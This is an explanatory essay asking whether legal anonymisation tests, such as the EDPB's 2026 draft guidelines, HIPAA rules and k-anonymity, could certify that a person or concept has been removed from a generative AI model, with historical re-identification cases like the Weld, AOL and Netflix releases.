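# Can anonymisation standards certify that a person or concept has been removed from a generative model?

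## Anonymised data, deleted data and removed concepts

Anonymisation means changing data about people until nobody can reasonably work out whom it describes. Hospitals, statistical offices and companies do it so that they can study or share records without exposing the people in them. In the European Union, anonymous data also falls outside data protection law. Developers of generative AI, the software that produces text or pictures on request, now make the similar-sounding claim that they have removed a person, an artist's style or a dangerous body of knowledge from a model they had already trained. No agreed test exists for checking such claims, and the question here is whether the existing tests for anonymity could be used.

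### One small table

The EU's law on the matter is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016). Under it, personal data means "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A name isn't necessary. An identification number, a location or some mix of physical, economic and social facts can be enough to pick a person out. Take four patients of an invented clinic:

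| Name | Code | Born | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg | K41 | 1951 | 6211 | asthma |
| Tomas Ruiz | P07 | 1984 | 6214 | diabetes |
| Ines Adler | D93 | 1984 | 6214 | asthma |
| Paul Okoro | T26 | 1990 | 6211 | migraine |

Each row is a record, which *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) describes as all the values known to relate to one individual. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted these guidelines as a draft for consultation in July 2026. In its current form, the whole table is personal data.

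Now suppose the clinic makes a copy without the first column and locks away the list that matches codes to names. The copy is pseudonymised. Because anyone with the list can reverse the step, the EDPB's *Pseudonymisation* (2025), a plain-language summary of earlier guidance, treats pseudonymised data as personal, even when another party keeps the list. Under the 2026 draft, the status of the data depends more on who holds it. The same copy may be personal data for the clinic and anonymous for an independent research institute that has no realistic way to get the list or otherwise identify the patients.

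Destroying the list would not make the table anonymous either. Anna Berg is the only patient in it born in 1951, so a neighbour who knows her age and knows she attends the clinic can find her diagnosis. A statement such as "a third of our 6,000 patients have asthma" is more likely to be anonymous, since the neighbour learns almost nothing about Anna in particular from it. But totals can also reveal information about individuals. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company pays its six engineers a total of €550,000, and an internal report lists the cost of a team containing five of them as €480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out the sixth engineer's pay by subtraction.

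The EDPB groups AI models with totals of this kind. It describes a trained model as data aggregated to represent correlations in the original information, and says that someone who prompts the model with a few known facts may be able to extract new ones about a particular person.

### What training leaves in the weights

A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Given any stretch of text, the weights determine the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training begins with more or less arbitrary weights. A program feeds in a passage from the training data, compares the model's predictions with the token that actually comes next, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. In an example from Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a trained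 model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after the words "The dog barked at the". To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves chance, so the same prompt can give different answers.

Most of what the weights encode is general in this way, but some of it is very specific. If training has made one sequence overwhelmingly probable, the model can reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta offers for download, the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and always selected the most probable next token. The model produced the text of the first Harry Potter novel. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) write in *The Files are in the Computer* that every large generative model memorises some portion of its training data.

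Image models work with pictures and captions instead of running text, but they show the same mixture. Emad Mostaque, who then ran the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion, boasted in 2022 that two billion images had been compressed into a file of two to four gigabytes. That leaves one or two bytes per picture, far too little to store them all, but the model can still reproduce some of them. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) reprints a training photograph beside Stable Diffusion's version, which is grainier and slightly shifted but plainly the same photograph.

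A clerk can delete Ines Adler from the clinic's table by removing the third row. A model has no equivalent row for her photograph, because each training example changes a great many weights and other examples change the same ones. Lemley and Cooper stress that the people who build these models typically don't know what a model has retained or where, so companies aren't hiding this information. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, conclude that there is no way to cleanly identify, target and delete a specific training example in the weights. A developer can instead remove the example from the training data, which does behave like a database, and train a new model from scratch, but for the largest models the cost is often prohibitive.

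### Asking a model and holding its weights

How much anyone can find in a model depends on what access they have to it. Most people have only query access, which means they type a prompt into a product such as ChatGPT or Claude and read the answer. The company can alter the prompt, screen the answer, and block users who probe too hard. As Lemley and Cooper point out, such a product may never return a passage that the underlying model has memorised.

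Someone who has a model's weights can do more with it than someone who can only query it. Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models can be downloaded, and whoever downloads one can run it without the filters in the company's service, read its probabilities directly instead of estimating them from answers, and train it further on material they choose. The developer can later correct the official version, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

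In *Short paper: Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for models that other people derive from a published model and pass on. Companies in these chains usually know only the companies directly before and after them, so a person's data can end up in models that the original developer doesn't know exist.

### Three promises

A clinic that anonymises its table keeps the medical information but breaks the link between it and the patients. The clinic may also keep the original table, because the EDPB counts processing as anonymisation if the result is anonymous, whether or not anyone deletes the source. If the clinic deletes the table instead, it has no record left to study. A developer who removes a concept from a model promises that the model will still work but will no longer know, or no longer produce, one particular thing.

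The law does not clearly separate anonymising data from deleting it. The GDPR has no clear definition of deletion, and the Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* interprets past case law as accepting several forms of it, including anonymisation. This makes the anonymity test attractive for models. If anonymising data can satisfy a duty to delete it, a developer may not need to locate the person's data in the model, only to show that nobody can identify the person from the model. The EDPB does not go that far, and its guidelines expressly leave aside the interpretation of rules that require erasure of the original data.

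"Removing a concept" is also ambiguous, in a more troublesome way. Researchers call it unlearning, a term that Bogen and colleagues find covers two aims. One is to remove the effect of chosen training data on the weights. The other is suppression, which means stopping certain content from appearing in the output. Successful suppression is weak evidence about the weights. *UNO* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method for image generators, concedes that a model trained not to produce something may still encode it, and that an attacker may be able to recover it.

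Keeping data out of training also doesn't guarantee that a model can't generate it. A model that never saw a given phone number can still produce it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues give the real example of CommonCanvas, an image model whose developers kept unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse out of the training data. Mickey still appeared in people's personal photographs in that data, and the model can draw something like him on request.

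Even in the training data, no definite set of records corresponds to a concept. A developer who wants to remove Spider-Man has to decide whether to delete photographs of children dressed as him for Halloween, and no algorithm can settle that. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) proposes reserving the term for the deletion of a definite set of training data, judged against a model retrained without that data. It treats removing an entity or a body of knowledge as compliance with a policy about what the model should do, which somebody has to write first. This distinction seems right, and it means that anyone asked to sign a statement that a concept is gone must first say what the concept includes.

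### Who wants a certificate

A certificate of removal would be a signed statement that a named thing has been removed from a named model, with the evidence for that claim and the claim's limits. The most obvious person to want one is someone who has asked for their personal data to be erased. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people that right on several grounds, including unlawful processing and the withdrawal of consent where no other lawful basis remains. *The right to erasure*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, sets out these grounds.

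Opinions differ on what the model's developer must then do. Grasshoff and colleagues cite legal scholars who hold that the person can demand full retraining, because no other method has a proven guarantee. They also cite the French regulator, CNIL, which accepts that a company may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much. Many companies only filter the output, which leaves the data in place. The practical reason for a certificate is that the person who made the request can't easily tell from outside which of these outcomes they got.

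Regulators have the same difficulty, though they have more power. A lawyer's summary of the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, *What Happens If an AI Model Is Developed With Unlawfully Processed Personal Data* (posted by Dissent, 2024), lists remedies ranging from a fine to deleting particular people's data to deleting the model. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been ordering companies to delete models since 2019. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a critical study of that remedy, finds that regulators and litigants now also invoke it when the harm comes from how a model is used rather than how its developer obtained the data.

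In 2014, the facial-recognition company Clarifai received about three million user photos from the dating site OkCupid. On 7 April 2026, it certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, and it said that the models trained on the photos were gone too, as Reuters reported in *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* adds that nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. An outsider may doubt whether every copy is gone, but the meaning of the statement is clear, because photos and models are files that a company either has or doesn't have. If Clarifai had kept the models and certified that they no longer contained the OkCupid users, it would have been much less clear what would make the statement true.

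Disputes over likeness and creative work create demand for that harder statement, because a developer facing a claim from one performer or songwriter will not want to scrap a whole model. Courts have not agreed on what a model contains. In 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, while the High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of images from the photo agency Getty.

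Safety claims raise the problem even when they don't concern a particular person. A developer may want to say that a model no longer has the knowledge to help with a biological weapon. The usual evidence is a lower score on a test such as WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber risks. Bogen and colleagues describe such scores as a proxy.

### Three invented cases

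Could a test designed to show that data no longer identifies anyone also show that a model no longer retains information about a person or concept? The answer may depend on what the developer claims to have removed and who can access the model's weights.

The first case is a retired school caretaker, a private person whose biography once appeared on a local-history website. The page gave her birthplace, her employers and an illness, and it ended up in the training data of a language model that the public can use only through a chat service. She asks the company to erase her. The anonymity test seems to fit this case best, because the biography is a record about an identifiable individual and she can point to the page. But retraining without the page might not be enough. Bogen and colleagues describe how a user could supply a few facts about someone absent from the training data and receive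 a plausible statement about that person's health, which the model generates from what it learned about similar people.

The second is a famous actor. An image model with downloadable weights has learned his face from thousands of captioned photographs, and the developer releases a new version with a statement that he is no longer in it. Anyone who sees the face will recognise him without any other information. The important question is whether someone who is free to retrain the new weights can still use them to produce his face. The old version also remains on other people's computers.

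The third is a living painter whose style the same image model can imitate. The training data included her paintings and other people's imitations of them. A picture of a harbour in her style may reveal no fact about her, so it is doubtful that a test about identifying people has anything to measure. The GDPR does not cover the personal data of the dead. If she died, the model's output would not change, but any claim she had under the regulation would end unless her country had made its own rule.

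## The legal test for anonymous data

The GDPR's articles define personal data but not anonymous data. Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, defines anonymous data as the reverse of personal data, meaning information that does not relate to an identified or identifiable natural person. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB splits this into two questions: whether the information relates to a person and, if so, whether that person is identified or identifiable. Data is anonymous if the answer to either question is no, and both answers can depend on who holds the data.

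### Information about a person

Information can relate to someone through its content, its purpose or its effect. A medical record relates to the patient through its content. The value of a house relates to the owner through its purpose when a tax office uses it to work out what the owner owes. The location of a taxi firm's cars can relate to the drivers through its effect. The firm may collect this data only to plan better routes, but it also shows when each driver takes a break, and the firm could treat drivers differently because of it.

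The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, reads "relates" broadly. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that a trainee accountant's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were information about him. The EDPB extends this reading to totals like the one that revealed the sixth engineer's pay.

### Who might identify the person

According to the EDPB, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. On a street where several people wear black suits and several are walking dogs, "the person in a black suit walking a dog" identifies someone if only one person fits both descriptions. An advertising firm that recognises the same device on several websites can identify the device's user without learning their name.

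Under Recital 26, whether data is anonymous depends on the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, either by the holder of the data or by another person. Lawyers argued for years over the words "another person". On an absolute reading, data is personal if any third party could identify the people in it, however unlikely that is. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) contrasts this with a relative reading, under which the test is whether the particular holder could realistically identify them. Three judgments have moved EU law towards the relative reading.

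In *Breyer* (2016), the German politician Patrick Breyer objected to federal government websites storing visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify a connection to the internet. The government could not tell from an address alone who had visited, but the visitor's internet provider could, because it knew which customer was using the address at the time. The Court held that the addresses were personal data for the government if it had a legal way to get the provider's information. German law seemed to offer one, because after a cyberattack a website operator could turn to the authorities, who could obtain the name. The Court added that a method does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

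*OC v Commission* (2024) concerned a 2020 press release in which OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, announced that it had uncovered fraud involving a research grant of about €1.1 million to a Greek university. OLAF did not name the scientist it accused, but readers could learn that she was young and Greek and that her father worked at the university. The lower court did not think this made her identifiable, but the Court of Justice disagreed. A press release is meant for journalists, some of whom are much better at research than the average reader, so the assessment had to account for their abilities.

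The most important of the three is *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, intervened in Banco Popular in 2017 and later invited its shareholders and creditors to comment. Stalla-Bourdillon, in *Between nuance and caution*, describes how the SRB filtered, categorised and generalised comments before passing them to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a code so that the SRB could later prove it had considered every one, but Deloitte had no access to the registration data linking codes to people. Some of those people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, sided with them and argued that pseudonymised data is always personal.

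The Court rejected that argument. It reasoned that if pseudonymised data were personal "in all cases and for every person", the recital's language about means would have no practical effect (Data Protection Report, *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law*, 2025). According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*, the Court had never said this explicitly before, though some lawyers had inferred it from *Breyer*.

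The SRB still lost the appeal. When an organisation collects personal data, it must tell people who the recipients will be, and at that moment the SRB knew who the commenters were. The Court therefore assessed the duty from the SRB's perspective and overturned the lower court's ruling in the SRB's favour, as heise online's *ECJ strengthens data protection* reported. So the comments could be anonymous for Deloitte while the SRB still owed the commenters everything the law requires for personal data.

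Data can still be personal even if its holder can't identify anyone in it. The EDPB reads the same judgment to mean that if a holder is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify the people in it, the data is personal for that recipient and, indirectly, for the holder. A contractor's data is judged by whether its client can identify people, so an agency that analyses customer records on a retailer's instructions holds personal data if the retailer can identify the customers, even if the agency can't.

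### An insignificant likelihood

For data to be anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant, but it need not be zero. A standard of zero would exclude almost all useful data, because a table of patient data detailed enough to be useful for research nearly always leaves some chance that somebody will recognise a patient. Neither the Court nor the EDPB has set a numerical threshold for "insignificant".

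An organisation has to judge from objective factors whether a means of identifying someone is reasonably likely to be used. These factors include how detailed and distinctive the data is, who can get access to it, what other information is obtainable and at what cost, and what technology exists or is foreseeable. Means available through someone else can also count. For example, if a business partner could not carry out an analysis itself but could easily hire someone who can, the analysis counts as one of the partner's means.

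*Breyer* allows an organisation to disregard illegal methods of identifying people. The EDPB accepts this as a starting point because most people obey the law most of the time, but evidence can rebut the assumption. In one example, a media company shares data with a public authority. The data is anonymous unless someone combines it with information on the company's servers, and hacking those servers is illegal. But the company's security is out of date, hackers have broken into similar systems before, and some of them live beyond the reach of EU law. The data is therefore anonymous for the authority, but not for hackers who might intercept it.

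A contract that forbids re-identification counts for less than a law, because the parties can change or ignore it. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) lists the treatment of contracts and legal bans among the points where the draft guidelines are stricter than many organisations' current practice.

The EDPB cautions against relying on the argument that nobody would be motivated to identify anyone. Motives are hard to demonstrate and can change, people sometimes identify others by accident, and circumstances can force a holder of the data to do it. The assessment may consider the value of the re-identified data, to the extent that it offsets the effort of obtaining it, and the risks to the person doing so. Value and motivation are closely related, since people often lack motivation because the data is worth little to them. But an assessor can at least estimate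 value from the data, without guessing at anyone's intentions.

The time and resources needed for re-identification have traditionally been a better defence, but that defence is getting weaker. According to the EDPB, most documented re-identification techniques need few resources and run in a reasonable time on ordinary hardware. Someone who needs more computing power can rent it. Most of the effort often goes into finding extra information scattered across many places. The EDPB expects AI, especially agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to reduce that effort too. An organisation that once called its data anonymous because an investigator would have needed weeks of searching may have to reassess that claim. If the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, the data becomes personal again, and the holder is accountable for what it does with the data from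 then on.

### Three criteria

These legal questions are hard to answer by inspecting a large dataset, so the EDPB offers three criteria to test it against. Data that meets all three should count as anonymous, although Sidley notes that the draft's wording on this is firmer in some places than in others.

Data meets the **No Record Isolation** criterion if it contains no unique combination of values relating to a single individual. According to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026), the draft's example is a set of five patient records giving sex, date of birth, postcode and an autoimmune disease. Every combination is unique, so the data fails. Replacing dates of birth with decades and shortening the postcodes might make some rows identical, but would make the table less informative. An assessor can generally check this criterion using only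 the dataset.

Data fails the **No Linkage** criterion if someone can match a record in it, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset. Testing for this requires knowing what other datasets exist. PPC Land describes a board game shop that removes names and contact details from its purchase records. Some customers also list the games they own on a public website. If a customer's purchases match one of those lists, the shop's data fails, even though it contains no names. Adding errors to the data doesn't reliably prevent matching, because some methods still work on inaccurate records. Answers to an opinion survey are likely to pass if they include no demographic details and nobody has recorded similar answers elsewhere.

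**No Inference** is the most complicated of the three. Data fails it if someone can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. A specific conclusion concerns a single identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests and must depend on the data under test rather than on general knowledge or facts about the wider population.

The EDPB gives the example of a company that asks its teams to rate its culture from 1 to 5 and shows each manager only how many people chose each score. If everyone in a team took part and nobody answered above 3, the manager can tell from the totals that every member of the team has a critical view.

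By contrast, a bank might find from historical loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and conclude that a new applicant with those characteristics is a high risk. This conclusion is about one person and may lead the bank to refuse them a loan. But it isn't a meaningful inference in the EDPB's sense, because the applicant was never in the records and the bank has only applied a general pattern. If nobody can trace how an inference was made, the EDPB suggests checking whether it can still be made without the person's record.

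Merely learning that someone's data was used can be an inference too. If a supposedly anonymous dataset comes from the members of a rowing club, anyone who works out that Alex's data went into it learns that Alex is a member. Researchers call this membership inference, and they use the same term for working out whether a person's data was in a model's training set.

### When a criterion fails

Failing a criterion doesn't automatically make data personal. A cinema survey with thirty free-text questions will produce a unique set of answers from almost every respondent, so it fails No Record Isolation. But the survey can still be anonymous if nothing in the answers points to a particular person, as PPC Land explains. The holder must then check whether anyone could use the isolated record to single out the respondent.

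Data that fails No Linkage gets a similar check. Suppose two datasets can be matched on a patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. If the match adds a name, the data is personal. If it adds only other attributes, the holder tests the combined record against all three criteria again.

An identification technique counts even if it succeeds against only one person. The EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every individual in it, so a low average likelihood is not enough. If one person in 10,000 does not meet that test, the holder must treat the whole dataset as containing personal data unless it handles the exposed record separately.

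However, whoever does the identifying needs adequate grounds for confidence in the result. In another of the EDPB's examples, someone uses data about a large organisation to estimate every employee's salary. The method works with significant confidence for one employee, but the person using it can only guess which one, so it is not effective enough to violate No Inference.

### Assessing the holders one by one

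Whether data is anonymous depends on who has it, so a full assessment has to consider each relevant person or organisation separately. The EDPB calls this the contextual approach and illustrates it with a research institute that holds a table of diagnoses. Anyone who knows a patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode, and knows that the patient is in the table, could link the table to that person. The institute lists who might obtain the table, including its own staff, accidental recipients, hackers, public authorities, and anyone they might pass it to.

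The patients' relatives know enough to make the link, but the institute considers it extremely unlikely that a leaked copy would reach them. The institute's staff have the table but never met the patients, and no record shows who took part. The institute concludes that nobody likely to see the table would know that a given person is in it. This reasoning holds only while the table stays where it is, because the relatives could read it if the institute published it online.

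An organisation can also take a simplified approach, in which it ignores the differences between holders and considers whether identification is possible in theory. Data that passes this test can safely be called anonymous, but data that fails may still be anonymous for some holders, so a complainant can't use a failed assessment to prove that an organisation has broken the law. In a contextual assessment, the assessor may overlook somebody's capabilities and wrongly declare the data anonymous, while the simplified approach is more likely to treat anonymous data as personal. The EDPB suggests that organisations use the simplified approach to find possible methods of identification and the contextual approach to judge how likely people are to use them.

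### The draft and the Digital Omnibus

The public consultation on the guidelines closed on 30 October 2026, and as of early December the EDPB did not appear to have adopted a final version. Sidley notes that much of the text of earlier EDPB drafts survived consultation.

The law behind the guidelines may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would have written part of *EDPS v SRB* into the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for an entity without means reasonably likely to be used to identify anyone. The proposal added that data would not become personal for that entity merely because a later recipient had such means. This addition would have removed the rule that a holder must consider what a more capable recipient could do. PPC Land reports that the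 Board and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion in February 2026 that the addition contradicted the judgment.

The existing definition still applies, and the member states have sided with the regulators on it. They announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the definition and add an amendment on pseudonymisation. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they would also clarify when someone is identifiable. Negotiations were to start once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. On 19 November, a coalition of campaigners, trade unions, academics and companies was still urging legislators not to weaken people's rights, in an appeal published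 as LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

### Other tests, and who signs

The table compares the EU's approach with its 2014 predecessor, the British test, the two routes to de-identification in the US health-privacy law HIPAA, and a numerical limit that regulators use for published clinical trial data.

| Test | What it measures | Who takes responsibility |
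|---|---|---|
| EU draft guidelines, 2026 | Whether identification is more than insignificantly likely for the relevant holders | The organisation that anonymises the data |
| EU Working Party opinion, 2014 | Whether anyone can single out a person, link records or infer information | The organisation that anonymises the data |
| UK motivated intruder test | Whether a determined and competent person would be likely to identify someone | The organisation, sometimes with outside testers |
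| HIPAA, fixed list | Whether 18 kinds of identifier are gone | The healthcare organisation |
| HIPAA, expert | Whether the risk of identification is very small | An expert, who documents the analysis |
| Clinical trial threshold | Whether the chance of a correct match is at most 0.09 | The drug company, subject to the regulator's review |

The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, introduced versions of the same three criteria in a 2014 opinion. McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* notes that No Record Isolation used to be called "No Singling Out". The new name helps to distinguish finding a unique row from identifying the person behind it, as in the cinema survey. Organisations that assessed their data under the 2014 opinion do not have to repeat the assessment, so older and newer datasets labelled "anonymous" may have been assessed differently.

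Neither version of the test results in an official certificate. The EDPB expects the organisation to keep records of how it anonymised the data and tested the result. A regulator might examine those records later, but nobody has to approve them first.

The UK kept the GDPR's wording when it left the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), works from the same recital. Under the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the risk of identification must be "sufficiently remote". An organisation judges this by imagining a motivated intruder who is reasonably competent, can use the internet, AI chatbots, libraries and public documents, and knows how to investigate, for instance by questioning people who might know more. The intruder might be a journalist, a stalker, an estranged partner or a researcher who wants to show that the anonymisation is weak. For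 valuable data, such as financial records, the organisation should also consider intruders who have specialist equipment or are willing to commit crimes.

The ICO's motivated intruder test assumes that someone wants to identify people in the data. Some judgement about motive remains, because the ICO also asks organisations to consider how likely an attempt is and how valuable the data would seem. A lucky guess doesn't count as identification. For example, suppose a bike-hire company publishes the distance travelled by each bike, with small random changes. Someone who knows a keen cyclist might guess which bike that person used, but couldn't be very sure, because many bikes have similar totals.

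Organisations can run the test themselves or hire specialists such as ethical hackers. They must document and justify their decision and keep it under review. In one of the ICO's examples, a researcher asks a public authority each year for statistics on a programme's participants. The authority answers for three years but refuses in the fourth, by which time there are fewer participants, a high-profile event has given people a reason to look for them, and media reports have made more information available. The ICO's guidance is under review following the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

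HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, gives health organisations a choice of two methods of de-identifying data. The simpler one, Safe Harbor, requires them to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, full-face photographs, most geographical detail below the level of a state, and all dates more precise than a year. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a person.

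The main attraction of using a list is that anybody can check data against it, but the list takes little account of how distinctive the rest of a record is. If the invented clinic were in the United States, it could remove the names and codes, shorten the postcodes as the rule requires, and keep the diagnoses and years of birth. Anna Berg would still be the only patient born in 1951. Her row could pass unless the clinic actually knew that someone could identify her from it. Under the EU draft, the row's uniqueness would trigger further analysis.

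HIPAA's other method, Expert Determination, comes closest to a signed certificate. A person with suitable statistical and scientific knowledge must determine that there is only a "very small" risk that an expected recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results that justify this conclusion. The rule sets no number for "very small" and requires no particular degree or licence. Some experts put an expiry date on their findings because technology and the availability of other data change.

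The European Medicines Agency publishes the clinical trial reports that drug companies submit when they seek approval for a medicine. Companies can either show that a report meets the Working Party's 2014 criteria or assess the risk of re-identification, for which the agency recommends a limit of 0.09. Health Canada uses the same figure.

The number comes from the size of a group. Suppose an outsider knows that a woman took part in a trial, along with her age band and country. If eleven participants share those characteristics, the outsider has one chance in eleven, or about 0.09, of picking the right record. With only five, the chance would be 0.2, and the company would have to use wider age bands or remove some detail. Researchers call this kind of grouping k-anonymity. For a public report, the company applies the limit to the participant who is easiest to identify, because the average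 risk could be low even if one person were easy to find. The company explains its method in an anonymisation report, which the agency reviews.

A 0.09 chance of a correct match, or about one in eleven, can be consistent with an "insignificant" legal likelihood. That figure applies once somebody has the report and attempts a match. The legal likelihood also depends on whether anyone has the means to try, and on whether they could be confident enough in the answer to treat the person differently.

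The calculation also depends on which facts the company thinks an outsider could know. If a local newspaper has described one participant's rare side effect, her group of eleven may shrink to one. The risk score won't reflect this unless the company counted side effects among the facts an outsider could know.

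## How people were identified in data released as anonymous

In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, gave researchers the hospital records of about 135,000 employees and relatives. It had deleted the names and addresses, and William Weld, then the governor, assured the public that this protected patients' privacy. But the records still included each patient's date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Latanya Sweeney, a graduate student, knew that Weld lived in Cambridge, and she bought the city's voter roll for twenty dollars. It listed the same three facts beside each voter's name. Six voters had Weld's date of birth, three of those were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could find the governor's hospital record.

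*Weaving Technology and Policy Together to Maintain Confidentiality* (Sweeney, 1997) describes how organisations removed names, addresses, telephone numbers and Social Security numbers from data before releasing it, and assumed that what remained was anonymous.

### Birth dates and k-anonymity

A date of birth looks harmless because many people share it, and half the population shares a person's sex. Together they are much more specific. Over a span of 80 years there are about 29,200 possible birth dates, and the two sexes make that 58,400 combinations. Take a town of 10,000 people spread evenly across them. The chance that one particular neighbour has a different combination from yours is 1 − 1/58,400, and the chance that all 9,999 neighbours do is

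(1 − 1/58,400)^9,999 ≈ 0.84.

So about 84% of the residents share their birth date and sex with nobody else in town. Real birth dates are less evenly spread, which lowers the figure somewhat. If a hospital releases only the year of birth, there are only 160 combinations of year and sex, each shared by about 60 people, so almost nobody is unique.

In 1998, Sweeney and the computer scientist Pierangela Samarati turned this remedy into a general rule, k-anonymity, the kind of grouping behind the 0.09 limit for clinical trial reports. A table is k-anonymous if every row is identical to at least k − 1 other rows in the columns that an outsider might use to find someone. Researchers call those columns quasi-identifiers. To meet the rule, the publisher makes their values coarser or deletes some of them. The invented clinic could publish its four patients as a 2-anonymous table:

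| Born | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–1990 | 6211 | asthma |
| 1951–1990 | 6211 | migraine |
| 1984 | 6214 | diabetes |
| 1984 | 6214 | asthma |

Anna Berg's neighbour can narrow her down to the first two rows, but can't tell whether she has asthma or migraine. If both patients had asthma, the neighbour would learn her diagnosis without knowing which row was hers. The clinic also has to guess correctly which columns an outsider could use. A neighbour who knows that Anna never gets migraines can use the diagnosis column to find her row.

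### Searches, films and medical bills

That guess is manageable for a table with three columns. It is much harder when a record contains hundreds of things a person did.

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches that some 650,000 of its users had made over three months. AOL had replaced the usernames with numbers and said that no personally identifiable data was linked to the accounts. But each user kept the same number throughout. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people with the surname Arnold, and for homes sold in one local subdivision. Two New York Times reporters followed these clues to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL withdrew the file within days, but others had already copied it.

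Two months later, Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films and gave contestants about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers. It had removed everything about the subscribers except their ratings and the dates. Netflix told contestants that even someone who knew all their own ratings "probably couldn't identify them reliably", because the file covered only a small sample of subscribers and the company had altered some of the data.

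Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, used a program that takes a few ratings known to an attacker and scores every record in the file against them. Rarely rated films count for more, since each film's weight is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it. A film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The program reports a match only if the best score beats the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations, which reduces the risk of a false match when the right person isn't in the sample. When the researchers deleted a target's record and ran the program again, it usually reported that the target was missing instead of picking somebody else.

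Eight ratings and their dates were enough to pick out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68% of the records. An attacker might learn that much by chatting with a colleague about films.

These figures show how distinctive the records were, but Narayanan and Shmatikov needed an outside source to link a record to a person. They used public ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), whose terms of service limited them to a sample of a few dozen users, and matched two of those users to records in the Netflix file. The matching records scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidates. Nobody confirmed the matches, but gaps that large are unlikely to be coincidences. One user's Netflix record also contained ratings of political, religious and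 gay-themed films, from which the researchers could guess at views he had not revealed on IMDb.

Netflix's alterations to the data made little difference. Narayanan and Shmatikov found two of their acquaintances in the file and compared their records with the ratings on their Netflix accounts. At most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one of them, and at most 5 of 229 for the other.

k-anonymity could not have rescued this release. Any film might be the one a colleague mentions, so every column is a possible quasi-identifier. Most subscribers had nobody in the file who had rated even a broadly similar set of films. To make each record identical to another, Netflix would have had to delete most of what the contestants needed.

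The Australian Department of Health took more precautions in 2016, when it published 30 years of medical and pharmaceutical bills for a tenth of the population. It left out names, encrypted the identity numbers of patients and doctors, shifted the dates and removed some rare events. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017), in *Health Data in an Open World*, found that a few mundane facts about a person were often enough to isolate their record, and that some patients could be named using public information. Because the data covered only a tenth of the population, a record that matched a person could belong to someone else if that person wasn't in the sample. The team used a second public dataset to check for this, and concluded with high confidence that some of its matches were correct.

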